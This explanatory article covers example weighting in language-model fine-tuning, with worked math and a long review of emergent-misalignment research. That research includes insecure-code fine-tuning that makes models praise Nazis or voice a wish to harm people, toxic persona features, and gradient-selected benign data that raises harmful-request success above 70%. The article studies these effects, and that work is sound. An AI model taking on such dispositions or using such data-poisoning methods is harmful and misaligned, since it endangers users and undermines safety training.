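# How weighting individual examples in fine-tuning changes what a model generalizes

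## What it means to weight a training example

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, or to change how an existing assistant behaves. In the most common form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each training example pairs a prompt with a response that the model should learn to reproduce. A dataset usually holds thousands of examples, which count equally by default. Weighting an example means making it count for more or less than the others. Because all the examples update the same parameters, reweighting them to change one behavior can also change others.

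### The weighted loss

A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to lower a loss, a number that is small when the model already finds the desired response likely. *SRFT* (2025), a paper on combining SFT with reinforcement learning, writes the loss of one example as a sum over the tokens of its response:

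$$\ell_i(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $x_i$ is the prompt of example $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens in its response $y_i$. $p_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability the model gives token $t$ of the response, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. Trainers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write responses rather than prompts.

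The weighted loss over a dataset of $N$ examples is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i}$$

where $w_i \ge 0$ is the example weight. Setting every $w_i$ to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one of them to 0 deletes that example. Raising a weight relative to the others is upweighting, and lowering it is downweighting. Training computes the gradient of $L$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way, many times over. The gradient of $L$ is just the weighted average of the gradients of the single examples.

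Because the denominator is the sum of the weights, only the ratios between weights matter, and upweighting some examples reduces the influence of the rest. For example, suppose 100 examples each have a weight of 1, and ten of them are raised to 5. Those ten go from 10% of the total weight to 50/140, or about 36%. The other ninety drop from 90% to about 64%, even though their weights are still 1.

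Statisticians weighted examples long before language models existed, to handle training data that come from one population when the model will be used on another. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the standard result for populations that differ only in how common each input is. Weighting each example by $p_{te}(x)/p_{tr}(x)$, the input's frequency in the new population divided by its frequency in the training data, makes the expected training loss equal the expected loss in the new population. The two populations therefore determine the right weights. In fine-tuning for behavior, there is often nothing comparable to determine them, and developers set the weights according to what they want more of.

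### Setting a weight in practice

A developer can give an example weight 5 by multiplying its loss by 5, by putting five copies in the dataset, or by drawing it five times as often as the others. With any of these methods, a weight of 0 is the same as deleting the example. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes training software with separate modules for selecting examples, changing the proportions of a mixture and scaling individual losses, though in theory these are all the same operation. Five copies add $5\ell_i$ to the numerator of the weighted average loss and 5 to its denominator, and drawing examples with probability proportional to $w_i$ gives the same gradient on average.

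Repeating an example $h$ times differs from multiplying its gradient by $h$ because training takes many small steps, and the gradient changes after each one. Karampatziakis and Langford (2010), in *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates*, start from the principle that an example of weight $h$ should act like $h$ ordinary examples, and show that multiplying the gradient by $h$ generally violates it. Suppose a linear model is trained with squared loss, at a learning rate where one ordinary step removes 30% of the error on an example. Five such steps leave $0.7^5$, or about 17%, of the error. One step with the gradient multiplied by 5 moves the prediction by 150% of the error, so it overshoots the target by half the original error.

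A second difference between scaling the loss and sampling more often is the variance of the gradient, even though its average is the same. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) considers a group that makes up 60% of a population but only 10% of the data. Scaling the loss gives each member of the group a weight of 6, so the correction comes in rare, large steps. Sampling the group more often spreads the same correction over frequent, moderate steps. In the paper's toy problem, which has one parameter and a loss with two minima, a run with scaled losses started next to the deeper minimum and jumped to the shallower one within a few steps, while a run with adjusted sampling stayed near the deeper one. The mechanism needs only noisy steps and very unequal weights, so it could also occur in a language model, although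 a language model is very different from a one-parameter problem.

Some routine settings of a trainer also interfere:

- **Gradient clipping** shrinks any batch gradient whose length exceeds a cap. A heavily upweighted example can hit the cap, which cancels part of its extra weight and shrinks the contribution of everything else in the batch too. Copies spread over separate batches mostly stay under it.
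- **Adam**, the usual optimizer for language models, divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. A factor common to all examples multiplies both parts and cancels, apart from a tiny stabilizing constant. So if a trainer skips the denominator of $L$ and every weight is 10, plain gradient descent takes steps ten times as large and Adam takes nearly the same steps as before.
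- **Per-batch normalization** divides by the weights in the current batch instead of those in the whole dataset. With one example per batch, the weights then vanish altogether.
- **Several epochs**, or passes over the data, multiply the visits to every example equally and leave the ratios alone. But an example's gradient shrinks as the model learns to predict it, so weight on an example that the model has already learned buys little.

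Deleting examples also reduces the number of training steps. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on 5,900 examples in batches of 16, which takes about 369 steps. Removing a fifth of the data cuts that to 295. They chose which examples to remove using influence scores, which estimate how much each example contributes to a behavior. Repeating some of the remaining examples to restore the number of steps hardly changed the results, so in that case the effect came from which examples were removed rather than from the lost steps.

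The number $w_i$ is therefore distinct from an example's effective weight, which is how much the example affects the final model once repetition, order, learning rate and training length are taken into account.

### Long and short answers

A developer who never sets weights still chooses them implicitly, because responses differ in length and the trainer has to average over them somehow. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example that applies directly to SFT, with one response of 5 tokens and a summed loss of 14, and another of 10 tokens and a summed loss of 19.

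| Averaging rule | Batch loss | Weight of each token, short response | Weight of each token, long response | Share of the short response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over tokens | (14 + 19) / 15 = 2.2 | 1/15 | 1/15 | 1/3 |
| Over responses | (2.8 + 1.9) / 2 = 2.35 | 1/10 | 1/20 | 1/2 |

In the notation above, averaging over tokens sets $w_i = 1$ on the summed loss, while averaging over responses sets $w_i = 1/n_i$. If a batch holds a 20-token refusal and a 980-token essay, the refusal has 2% of the weight when averaging over tokens and 50% when averaging over responses. When a dataset has short refusals and long helpful answers, the choice of average therefore changes the balance between refusing and helping that the model learns, though people rarely think of that line of code as a decision about values.

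Weighting every response equally does not make their gradients equal in size either. *LESS* (2024), which selects fine-tuning data by comparing gradients, found that the gradient of a response's average loss tends to shrink as responses get longer.

The weighting rule can also change by accident. When a batch does not fit in memory, trainers split it and accumulate the gradients of the pieces. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly documented post-training recipe, shows that processing two responses together weighted every token equally, whereas processing them one at a time and averaging the results weighted every response equally. The team fixed this by summing the losses over tokens instead of averaging them. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found the same error in several widely used training frameworks. Correcting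 this error alone raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter math model from 48.3 to 49.1, a gain about as large as the spread between repeated runs. This suggests the error has little effect on math scores, but they did not measure dispositions, which could be more sensitive to the balance between short and long answers.

Neither rule is correct in every case. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) used both in turn, first averaging over all output tokens and then over conversations, to keep long outputs from dominating. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026), which trains a model to fill in masked tokens, notes that averaging over samples encourages short outputs. As a compromise, it scales each sample's loss by the inverse square root of its number of masked tokens.

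### Measuring what changed

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many prompts, including prompts unlike the training data. Examples are flattery and readiness to admit ignorance. The target behavior is the one that changing the example weights is meant to strengthen or weaken, and an off-target shift is a change in any other behavior.

The target behavior is usually easy to measure. To test a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used 100 held-out coding prompts and had a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for insecurity. Off-target shifts are harder to measure because nobody knows in advance which behaviors will change. The common approach is to ask the model open-ended questions, sample several answers to each, have a judge score them, and report the misalignment rate, which is the share of answers that score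 below a threshold. Paulo and colleagues used 44 questions with 10 answers each, scored from 0 to 9, and counted scores under 3 as misaligned. They trained 12 models on each filtered dataset, combining four random initializations with three data orders.

Many runs are needed because scores vary with the random seed. Three 70-billion-parameter models in *Tulu 3*, trained alike except for the seed, averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 on its benchmarks. If each weighting were run only once, a two-point effect from reweighting would be indistinguishable from this variation. Judge models add another kind of noise, since a judge that scores consistently can still differ from other judges. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), two judge models scored the same 100 answers and agreed only moderately (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.63, where 1 is perfect), although one of them gave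 the same score 94% of the time on a second pass.

A fine-tuned model may also give bad answers because training has damaged it. To guard against this, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 out of 100 for the behavior in question and above 50 for coherence. The study compares each model with its own starting point, drops test questions from the training domain, and for nearly every harmful dataset trains a control on the same prompts with good answers. Its benchmark also scores eight behaviors separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate had quite different profiles across these behaviors, so changing the example weights could replace one bad disposition with another without changing the overall rate.

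### The insecure-code experiment

Much of the evidence on off-target shifts builds on one experiment. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. The responses contained security holes but did not mention them. According to the *Peer Review File* of the version in *Nature*, the researchers had removed comments and screened the code for security-related words, so the data did not look malicious on the surface. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as intended. It also praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and expressed a wish to harm people when asked questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain.

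The rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein put it at 20% on eight questions that the original team had picked for their interesting answers, and at 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the better guide to how common the behavior was, and the gap shows how much the choice of questions can inflate the rate. A referee for *Nature* pressed this point, and the team replied that the effect's exact size mattered less than its existence.

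The effect has replicated, but unevenly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it at OpenAI with a stricter judge and three seeds, and got stronger effects from bad advice on subjects like health and car repair. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open models they tested showed it on both seeds, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. This looks more like a limit of the insecure-code data than a general size threshold, since Paulo and colleagues found a misalignment rate of about 45% in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on bad career advice.

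Two controls help explain the original result. Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests stayed aligned, so fine-tuning on code alone did not cause the misalignment. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code also stayed aligned when the user openly asked for it, for instance to teach a class on security. Betley and colleagues suggested that writing insecure code on request does not imply a malicious author. A referee suggested a simpler explanation, that the educational framing acts as a benign cue which overrides the broader generalization.

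Later work complicates both. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the newer GPT-4.1 on the educational data. They found almost no misalignment on the usual questions, but 7.1% when they wrapped the same questions in classroom language like that of the training prompts. If that language were only a benign cue, it should have reduced misalignment. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, with a rate of 0.3%.

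The two insecure datasets contain the same responses, each with weight 1, yet they produce different dispositions. A weight multiplies the gradient of a whole example, including the prompt, rather than applying to a response alone or to a value. The weight doesn't by itself determine what the model generalizes from that example.

These experiments compared whole datasets, which amounts to giving one set of examples full weight and another none. In practice, developers usually choose something in between, keeping the data but giving some examples more weight. This will often change the target behavior as intended, but what else does it change?

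## How one weighted update changes answers to unrelated prompts

For a small training step, basic calculus gives the size of the change in any one answer, including an answer to an unrelated prompt.

### The first-order change

Let $f(\theta)$ be any number that depends smoothly on the model's parameters, such as the log-probability of a particular answer to an unrelated question. One step of gradient descent on example $i$, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the parameters by $\Delta\theta = -\eta\, w_i \nabla \ell_i$. Over a small enough step $f$ is nearly linear, so it changes by its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

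$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f \cdot \Delta\theta = -\eta\, w_i\, \nabla f \cdot \nabla \ell_i$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Suppose $f$ is the log-probability of answer $j$ to some other prompt, which equals $-\ell_j$. Then $\Delta f \approx \eta\, w_i \nabla \ell_j \cdot \nabla \ell_i$, so training on example $i$ makes answer $j$ more likely whenever the dot product of the two loss gradients is positive. The formula doesn't require the two prompts to be about the same subject.

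The learning rate and the weight $w_i$ affect the update only through their product. In one small step on one example, tripling $w_i$ triples the change in every $f$, so the ratio between the intended change and the off-target shifts stays the same. Changing the weight alters that ratio only when the batch includes other examples whose gradients point in different directions, because the update adds the examples' gradients in proportion to their weights.

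The other two factors depend on the state of the model. $\nabla \ell_i$ is large when the model assigns a low probability to the training response, and $\nabla f$ measures how easily the other answer changes. If the model is choosing between two answers, the probability $p$ of one of them changes at a rate of $p(1-p)$ per unit of its log-odds. The same small change in log-odds therefore changes the probability of an answer at 50% about 25 times as much as that of an answer at 1%. A harmful answer can stay rare while its log-odds rise, and a test that samples a few answers will miss the change.

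The formula describes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the step for each parameter, so some parameters count for more in the overlap. LoRA fine-tuning trains small low-rank matrices added to the model and leaves the original parameters fixed, so only the added parameters count in the overlap.

### A model with two parameters

A logistic model with two parameters is small enough to check by hand. It gives each prompt a probability of a harmful answer, $P(\text{harmful}) = 1/(1+e^{-\theta \cdot x})$, where $x$ is the prompt's two features and $\theta$ is the two parameters. Training prompt A has features (1,1) and the label "harmful". An unrelated prompt B has features (0,1), so it shares only the second feature with A. Both parameters start at zero, so the probability of a harmful answer starts at 0.50 for both prompts.

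The gradient of the loss on A is $(P-1)\,x = (-0.5, -0.5)$. With a step size of 1, one update moves the parameters to (0.5, 0.5) at weight 1 and to (1.5, 1.5) at weight 3. The last two rows add B to the batch with the label "harmless" and a weight of 1.

| Batch | Parameters after one step | P(harmful) on A | P(harmful) on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at weight 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| A at weight 3 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.95 | 0.82 |
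| A at weight 1, B at weight 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| A at weight 3, B at weight 1 | (1.5, 1.0) | 0.92 | 0.73 |

In the first two rows, the batch never contains B, yet the answer to B becomes more harmful because B's gradient shares a component with A's. Adding B with the correct label at equal weight cancels this shift exactly, but it also slows the learning of A, which reaches 0.62 instead of 0.73. When A has three times the weight, B ends at 0.73 even though the batch contains B with a harmless label. (These steps add the weighted gradients without dividing by the total weight. Dividing makes the steps smaller, but B still rises in the last case, to 0.56.) These results come from a single step, and with more steps the model could fit both labels.

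The first-order formula predicts 0.625 for B in the first row, close to the actual 0.622. In the second row it predicts 0.875 for B, which is too high, and 1.25 for A, which is impossible for a probability. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a shift well, but not its size when the weight is large.

Two prompts can share features without overlapping. If B had features (1,−1), its dot product with A would be zero, so training on A alone would leave B at 0.50 whatever weight A was given.

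### Overlap in language models

In a language model nobody can read the overlap off two features. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one step into parts that are easier to reason about. After a step on prompt $x_u$ with response $y_u$, the log-probabilities of the possible outputs for another prompt $x_o$ change by

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\; \mathcal{A}(x_o)\; \mathcal{K}(x_o, x_u)\; \mathcal{G}(x_u, y_u)$$

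$\mathcal{G}$ is the gap between what the model currently predicts for the training example and the response it should learn. The example's weight multiplies this term. $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, is the product of the model's gradients on the two inputs and measures how similarly the model treats them. $\mathcal{A}$ depends only on the current predictions for $x_o$ and accounts for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. In a network that reads handwritten digits, $\mathcal{K}$ is fairly large between a 4 and a 9, so learning to label a 4 correctly also raises the probability that the network labels a 9 as a 4.

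Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned six small open models, with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of two conversation datasets. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability each model gave to various responses to 500 of the training prompts. The probability of the trained responses rose steadily. The probability of reworded versions rose a little at first and then fell, while that of scrambled versions fell from the start. The probability of responses to other training questions kept rising, so after fine-tuning the model was more likely to answer one question with material from another. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as one reason fine-tuning can increase some kinds of hallucination.

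Training on one response written by ChatGPT also raised the probability of other ChatGPT responses, regardless of their content. An update can therefore affect responses that aren't similar in meaning to the training example, which makes it hard to predict from reading the data which answers an upweighted example will change. These runs tracked the probability of particular wordings, though, which is only weak evidence about the model's dispositions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which deals with models that refuse harmless requests, applies the same decomposition to the first token of a response. This comes closer to measuring a disposition, because that token largely determines whether the model refuses.

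A negative weight on a bad example may not simply reverse its effects, although the formula might suggest it would. Ren and Sutherland found a problem with this approach in direct preference optimization, a method that raises the probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones. Pushing down a response that is already unlikely moves probability from nearly all the alternatives to the output the model already favored most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues that this distortion can spread to other prompts, which is a good reason to keep example weights at zero or above.

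Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, measured gradient overlap for emergent misalignment. They collected harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming from two models, a Qwen and a Mistral, that had already become misaligned through training on insecure code. They then compared the gradients of those answers with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. A random insecure example overlapped more with the harmful answers than a random secure one did 60% of the time in Qwen and 87% of the time in Mistral, where chance would give 50%. Both figures are for models at the end of fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the gradients overlapped at the first step. They also show only which kind of code tended to overlap more, not how large the overlap was.

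An experiment by He, Xia and Henderson (2024), recounted by Reddy and colleagues, gives stronger evidence that overlap matters. They selected 100 harmless training examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of safe answers. Fine-tuning on these examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Lists, bullet points and math questions were overrepresented among the selected examples.

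### Persona features

The best-known explanation of why bad code and bad life advice would share a gradient component comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. They looked for the shared component in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has a direction in activation space, and many correspond to a recognizable concept.

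Wang and colleagues compared the features' activity on the test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they selected 1,000 whose activity had increased a lot, then added each one's direction to the activations to see whether behavior changed. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest is most active on speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine are active on sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice.

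One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. When the fine-tuning data contain bad advice, strengthening a character who would give such advice lowers the loss. This also changes the model's answers on other subjects, because the same character influences them. In the first-order formula, the character corresponds to a component that the training gradient shares with the gradients of many unrelated harmful answers.

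Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination. Steering aligned models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. This is good evidence that the features can cause misalignment, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning causes it mainly through them, because adding a direction by hand is a different intervention from training.

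Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad responses in a dataset of fixed size, which effectively changes the relative weight of good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of responses were bad in the health advice data and 75% in the code data. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when measured misalignment was still zero. This is expected if harmful answers start out very unlikely, because their log-odds can rise a good deal before any appear in a sample. A model can therefore change internally at a low weight even when its measured misalignment rate is zero.

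Good examples also change answers to unrelated prompts. The team took the GPT-4o that insecure code had misaligned and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps with four examples each, misalignment fell to 0.5%. Training on secure code worked slightly better and also left the model less likely to write insecure code, so the health advice seems to have suppressed the broad behavior more than the narrow one. The speed of this recovery may be misleading, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a similarly quick recovery in other experiments depended largely on differences in response length between the datasets.

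### Broad and narrow solutions

The persona account doesn't explain why a model trained on bad medical advice learns more than to give bad medical advice, when that alone could fit the data. Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, argue that training favors the broad solution because it is easier to reach. In Reddy and colleagues' summary of the argument, the broad solution has a lower loss, is more stable, and matters more for predicting pretraining text than the narrow one.

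The two-parameter model shows how a broad solution can require a smaller parameter change than a narrow one. The narrow solution (1, 0) and the broad solution (0.5, 0.5) both put A at 0.73, but the narrow one leaves B at 0.50 while the broad one raises it to 0.62. The narrow solution is a distance of 1 from the starting point, and the broad one is only about 0.71 away. Gradient descent reaches the closer solution because both features help with A and nothing in the data about A penalizes the effect on B. A developer who wants the narrow solution has to add that penalty, for instance by including B with a harmless label.

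In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to find a narrower solution by changing only the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice under 29 schedules. No schedule meaningfully improved alignment on other questions while keeping training loss similar or lower. Across most of their models and datasets, broad misalignment grew as training loss fell.

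This fits the argument of Soligo and colleagues but does not test it hard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same solution. A schedule also changes the learning rate for every example together, so under the first-order formula there is little reason to expect it to separate a narrow change from a broad one. Changing the relative weights of conflicting examples would be a better test.

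How easily misalignment spreads may also depend on what the model learned before. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained a model to do synthetic tasks in five domains properly, then fine-tuned it on misaligned responses from one domain. Misalignment spread further to the other domains for the tasks the model had learned well. One possible reason is that a well-learned task relies more on representations it shares with other domains, so the gradients overlap more, but the correlation alone can't establish that.

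### How much do misaligned models have in common?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) disputes two predictions of the hypothesis that one evil persona causes all emergent misalignment: that models trained on different bad datasets should resemble each other internally, and that each of these models should behave badly in all areas.

Researchers took 822 real user prompts that could plausibly get a harmful answer and used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each prompt was from the center of the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation, averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The researchers grouped prompts into bins of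 up to 20 and reported the best layer of each model, so distance would predict single answers less well. With the advice datasets, but not with insecure code, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which may explain part of the correlation.

Models that Li and colleagues only instructed to be evil showed no consistent relation with distance (an average of −0.08). They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. But in one of the four models, Olmo, the evil instruction produced as strong a relation as fine-tuning did. Also, an instruction to be evil applies equally to every prompt, whereas fine-tuning could strengthen a persona that becomes more active the more a prompt resembles the training data. The result counts against the claim that the model switches completely to an evil character, but Wang and colleagues don't need a claim that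 strong.

The prediction that the models resemble each other internally fails more clearly. Li and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from each fine-tuned model, which is the average difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. In Olmo, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%.

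Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that misaligned models had more in common in their attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, then ranked the heads by how much each contributed to the misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three models. When they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs, the misalignment rate fell from 39% to 23% in the medical model, from 51% to 13% in the financial model and from 42% to 11% in the sports model. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect.

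The test used only nine prompts and one base model, and more than half of the medical model's misalignment survived, so these heads are only part of the mechanism. All three datasets consist of advice, and Li and colleagues also found similar directions for advice data, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Models trained on similar kinds of data seem to share part of a mechanism, while insecure code seems to work at least partly through a different one. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that their insecure-code model had the most distinctive pattern of active persona features.

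This means the effects of weighting different kinds of bad examples may not simply add up. If a dataset contains both bad medical advice and bad financial advice, upweighting the medical advice will probably push the model further in a direction it is already moving. The combined effect is much harder to predict if the dataset contains insecure code instead of the financial advice.

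## Why the effect of weights can fade as training continues

The first-order formula describes one small step, but a training run can take thousands. As the model learns an example, that example's gradient shrinks, so its weight has less effect on each update. If training continues until the model fits every example (called interpolation), two runs with very different weights can produce nearly the same model.

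### Weights in a model that cannot fit everything

Classical importance weighting, with its ratio $p_{test}(x)/p_{train}(x)$, works because the training frequency cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{train}\!\left[\frac{p_{test}(x)}{p_{train}(x)}\,\ell(x)\right] = \int p_{train}(x)\,\frac{p_{test}(x)}{p_{train}(x)}\,\ell(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_{test}[\ell(x)]$$

The effect of importance weighting on the trained model depends on whether the model has to compromise between examples. Suppose 90 training examples are of one type, with the correct answer 0, and 10 are of another, with the correct answer 1, but the two types will be equally common in use. A model that can only give one answer for both types, trained with squared loss, settles on the average, 0.1. The importance weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for the common type and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the rare one. They move the answer to 0.5, the best single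 answer when the types are equally common. But a model that can answer the two types separately will learn 0 and 1 under any positive weights, because it can fit both types without error.

Byrd and Lipton (2019) also point out in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* that a straight line fitted to curved data must miss somewhere, and that the weights determine where. Deep networks can usually fit every training point, so it's less obvious how weights should affect them.

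Weighting also increases variance. In the example above, ten examples carry half the total weight, so the result depends heavily on which ten happened to be in the dataset. The average squared weight, here about 2.8, measures this increase. It appears in a bound on test error that Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved for neural networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. In one term of the bound, the 100 weighted examples count as only 100/2.8, or about 36, unweighted ones.

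### Byrd and Lipton's experiments

Byrd and Lipton trained a small image network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They tried class weights from 256:1 to 1:256 and trained for 1,000 epochs with nine random seeds per weighting. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labeled as dogs. By the end, that number had no clear relationship to the weights.

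The networks also made similar predictions for individual images. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over the nine seeds for each of 17 weightings, and on average 82% of the weightings agreed on a test image. Within a single weighting, 78% of the seeds agreed. A majority vote removes some of the noise from the seeds, so the two figures aren't quite comparable, but they suggest that the weights mattered little more than the seed by then.

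The effect of the weights also faded with the Adam optimizer. It faded even with 5% of the labels flipped, because the network could memorize the wrong labels too. The effect also faded when BERT, an early pretrained language model, was fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases, but not within the usual three or four epochs. With the more extreme weights, the share of sentence pairs that BERT labeled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to stabilize.

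The effect of the weights did not always fade. L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, preserved some of it. So did batch normalization, which rescales a network's activations using the statistics of each batch, although Byrd and Lipton could not fully explain why. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not help. Early stopping, or ending training before the model has fully fitted the data, works simply because the weights matter most early on. Byrd and Lipton found the reliance on L2 regularization unsatisfying because if a weight's effect depends on the strength of the penalty, it is unclear how a developer should choose that strength.

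Removing examples had a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the final network assigned more images to the other class, and adjusting the loss weights to compensate did not restore the balance. Over a long training run, a weight of 0 can therefore have a very different effect from a weight of 1/256, even though their effects are almost the same at the first step.

### The maximum-margin solution

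Classifiers normally train with cross-entropy, the same negative log-probability that language models use. For a choice between two answers, let the margin $m_i$ be the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer on example $i$. When the margin is large, the loss is close to $e^{-m_i}$, so the weighted loss is

$$w_i\,e^{-m_i} = e^{-(m_i - \ln w_i)}$$

A weight therefore has the same effect as subtracting a constant from the margin. Even a weight of 256 subtracts only about 5.5. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its parameters. The margins then grow without limit, so the constant matters less and less.

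Soudry and colleagues, whose theorem inspired Byrd and Lipton's experiments, proved that for a linear classifier, this process makes the direction of the parameters converge to the maximum-margin solution, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* why weights can't move this boundary. A weight of 3 is equivalent to three copies of an example, and copies sit at the same point as the original, so the distances to the boundary stay the same.

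The two-parameter model from the previous section shows how this happens. With prompt A labeled "harmful" and prompt B labeled "harmless", the margins are $m_A = \theta_1 + \theta_2$ and $m_B = -\theta_2$. The smallest parameters that make both margins at least 1 are (2,−1), so with long training the parameters tend toward that direction whatever the positive weights. After a large number of steps $t$ with a step size of 1, the margins are approximately

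$$m_A \approx \ln\frac{w_A t}{2}, \qquad m_B \approx \ln\frac{w_B t}{3}$$

The table shows the ratio $\theta_2/\theta_1$, which is −0.5 at the maximum-margin solution. It also shows the answer to a new prompt C, which has features (1,2) and never appears in training.

| Steps | Ratio, equal weights | Ratio, A at weight 3 | P(harmful) on C, equal weights | P(harmful) on C, A at weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
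| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | −0.48 | −0.44 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.49 | −0.47 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Limit | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.82 |

After 1,000 steps, both models answer A and B correctly with over 99% probability, and their parameters point in similar directions. The remaining difference shrinks very slowly because the margins grow only logarithmically with the number of steps.

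The answer to C still depends on the weights, however long training lasts. C lies exactly on the limiting boundary, so its log-odds equal the difference between the two margins, and tripling A's weight permanently adds $\ln 3$ to that difference. The theorem covers only the direction of the parameters, which determines the answer to any prompt off the boundary, so it doesn't guarantee equal probabilities on prompts that the training data leave undecided. Questions about a model's values may sometimes be like C when the training data are about something else, but nobody has shown this for a language model.

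### When weights keep their effect

Xu and colleagues extended the theory and showed that weights can still help in a finite training run. They proved that any bounded positive weights lead a linear classifier to the same direction, and that the distance from this direction shrinks at a rate of about $1/\ln t$. The weights affect how quickly the model approaches this direction, and larger weights on the examples nearest the boundary speed it up. In the two-parameter model, weights of 2 for A and 3 for B work best because every step then moves the parameters in exactly the direction (2,−1). For neural networks, they proved that the margin also reaches the same limit under very weak regularization. In a shorter run, a good choice of weights can give a larger margin and a better bound on test error.

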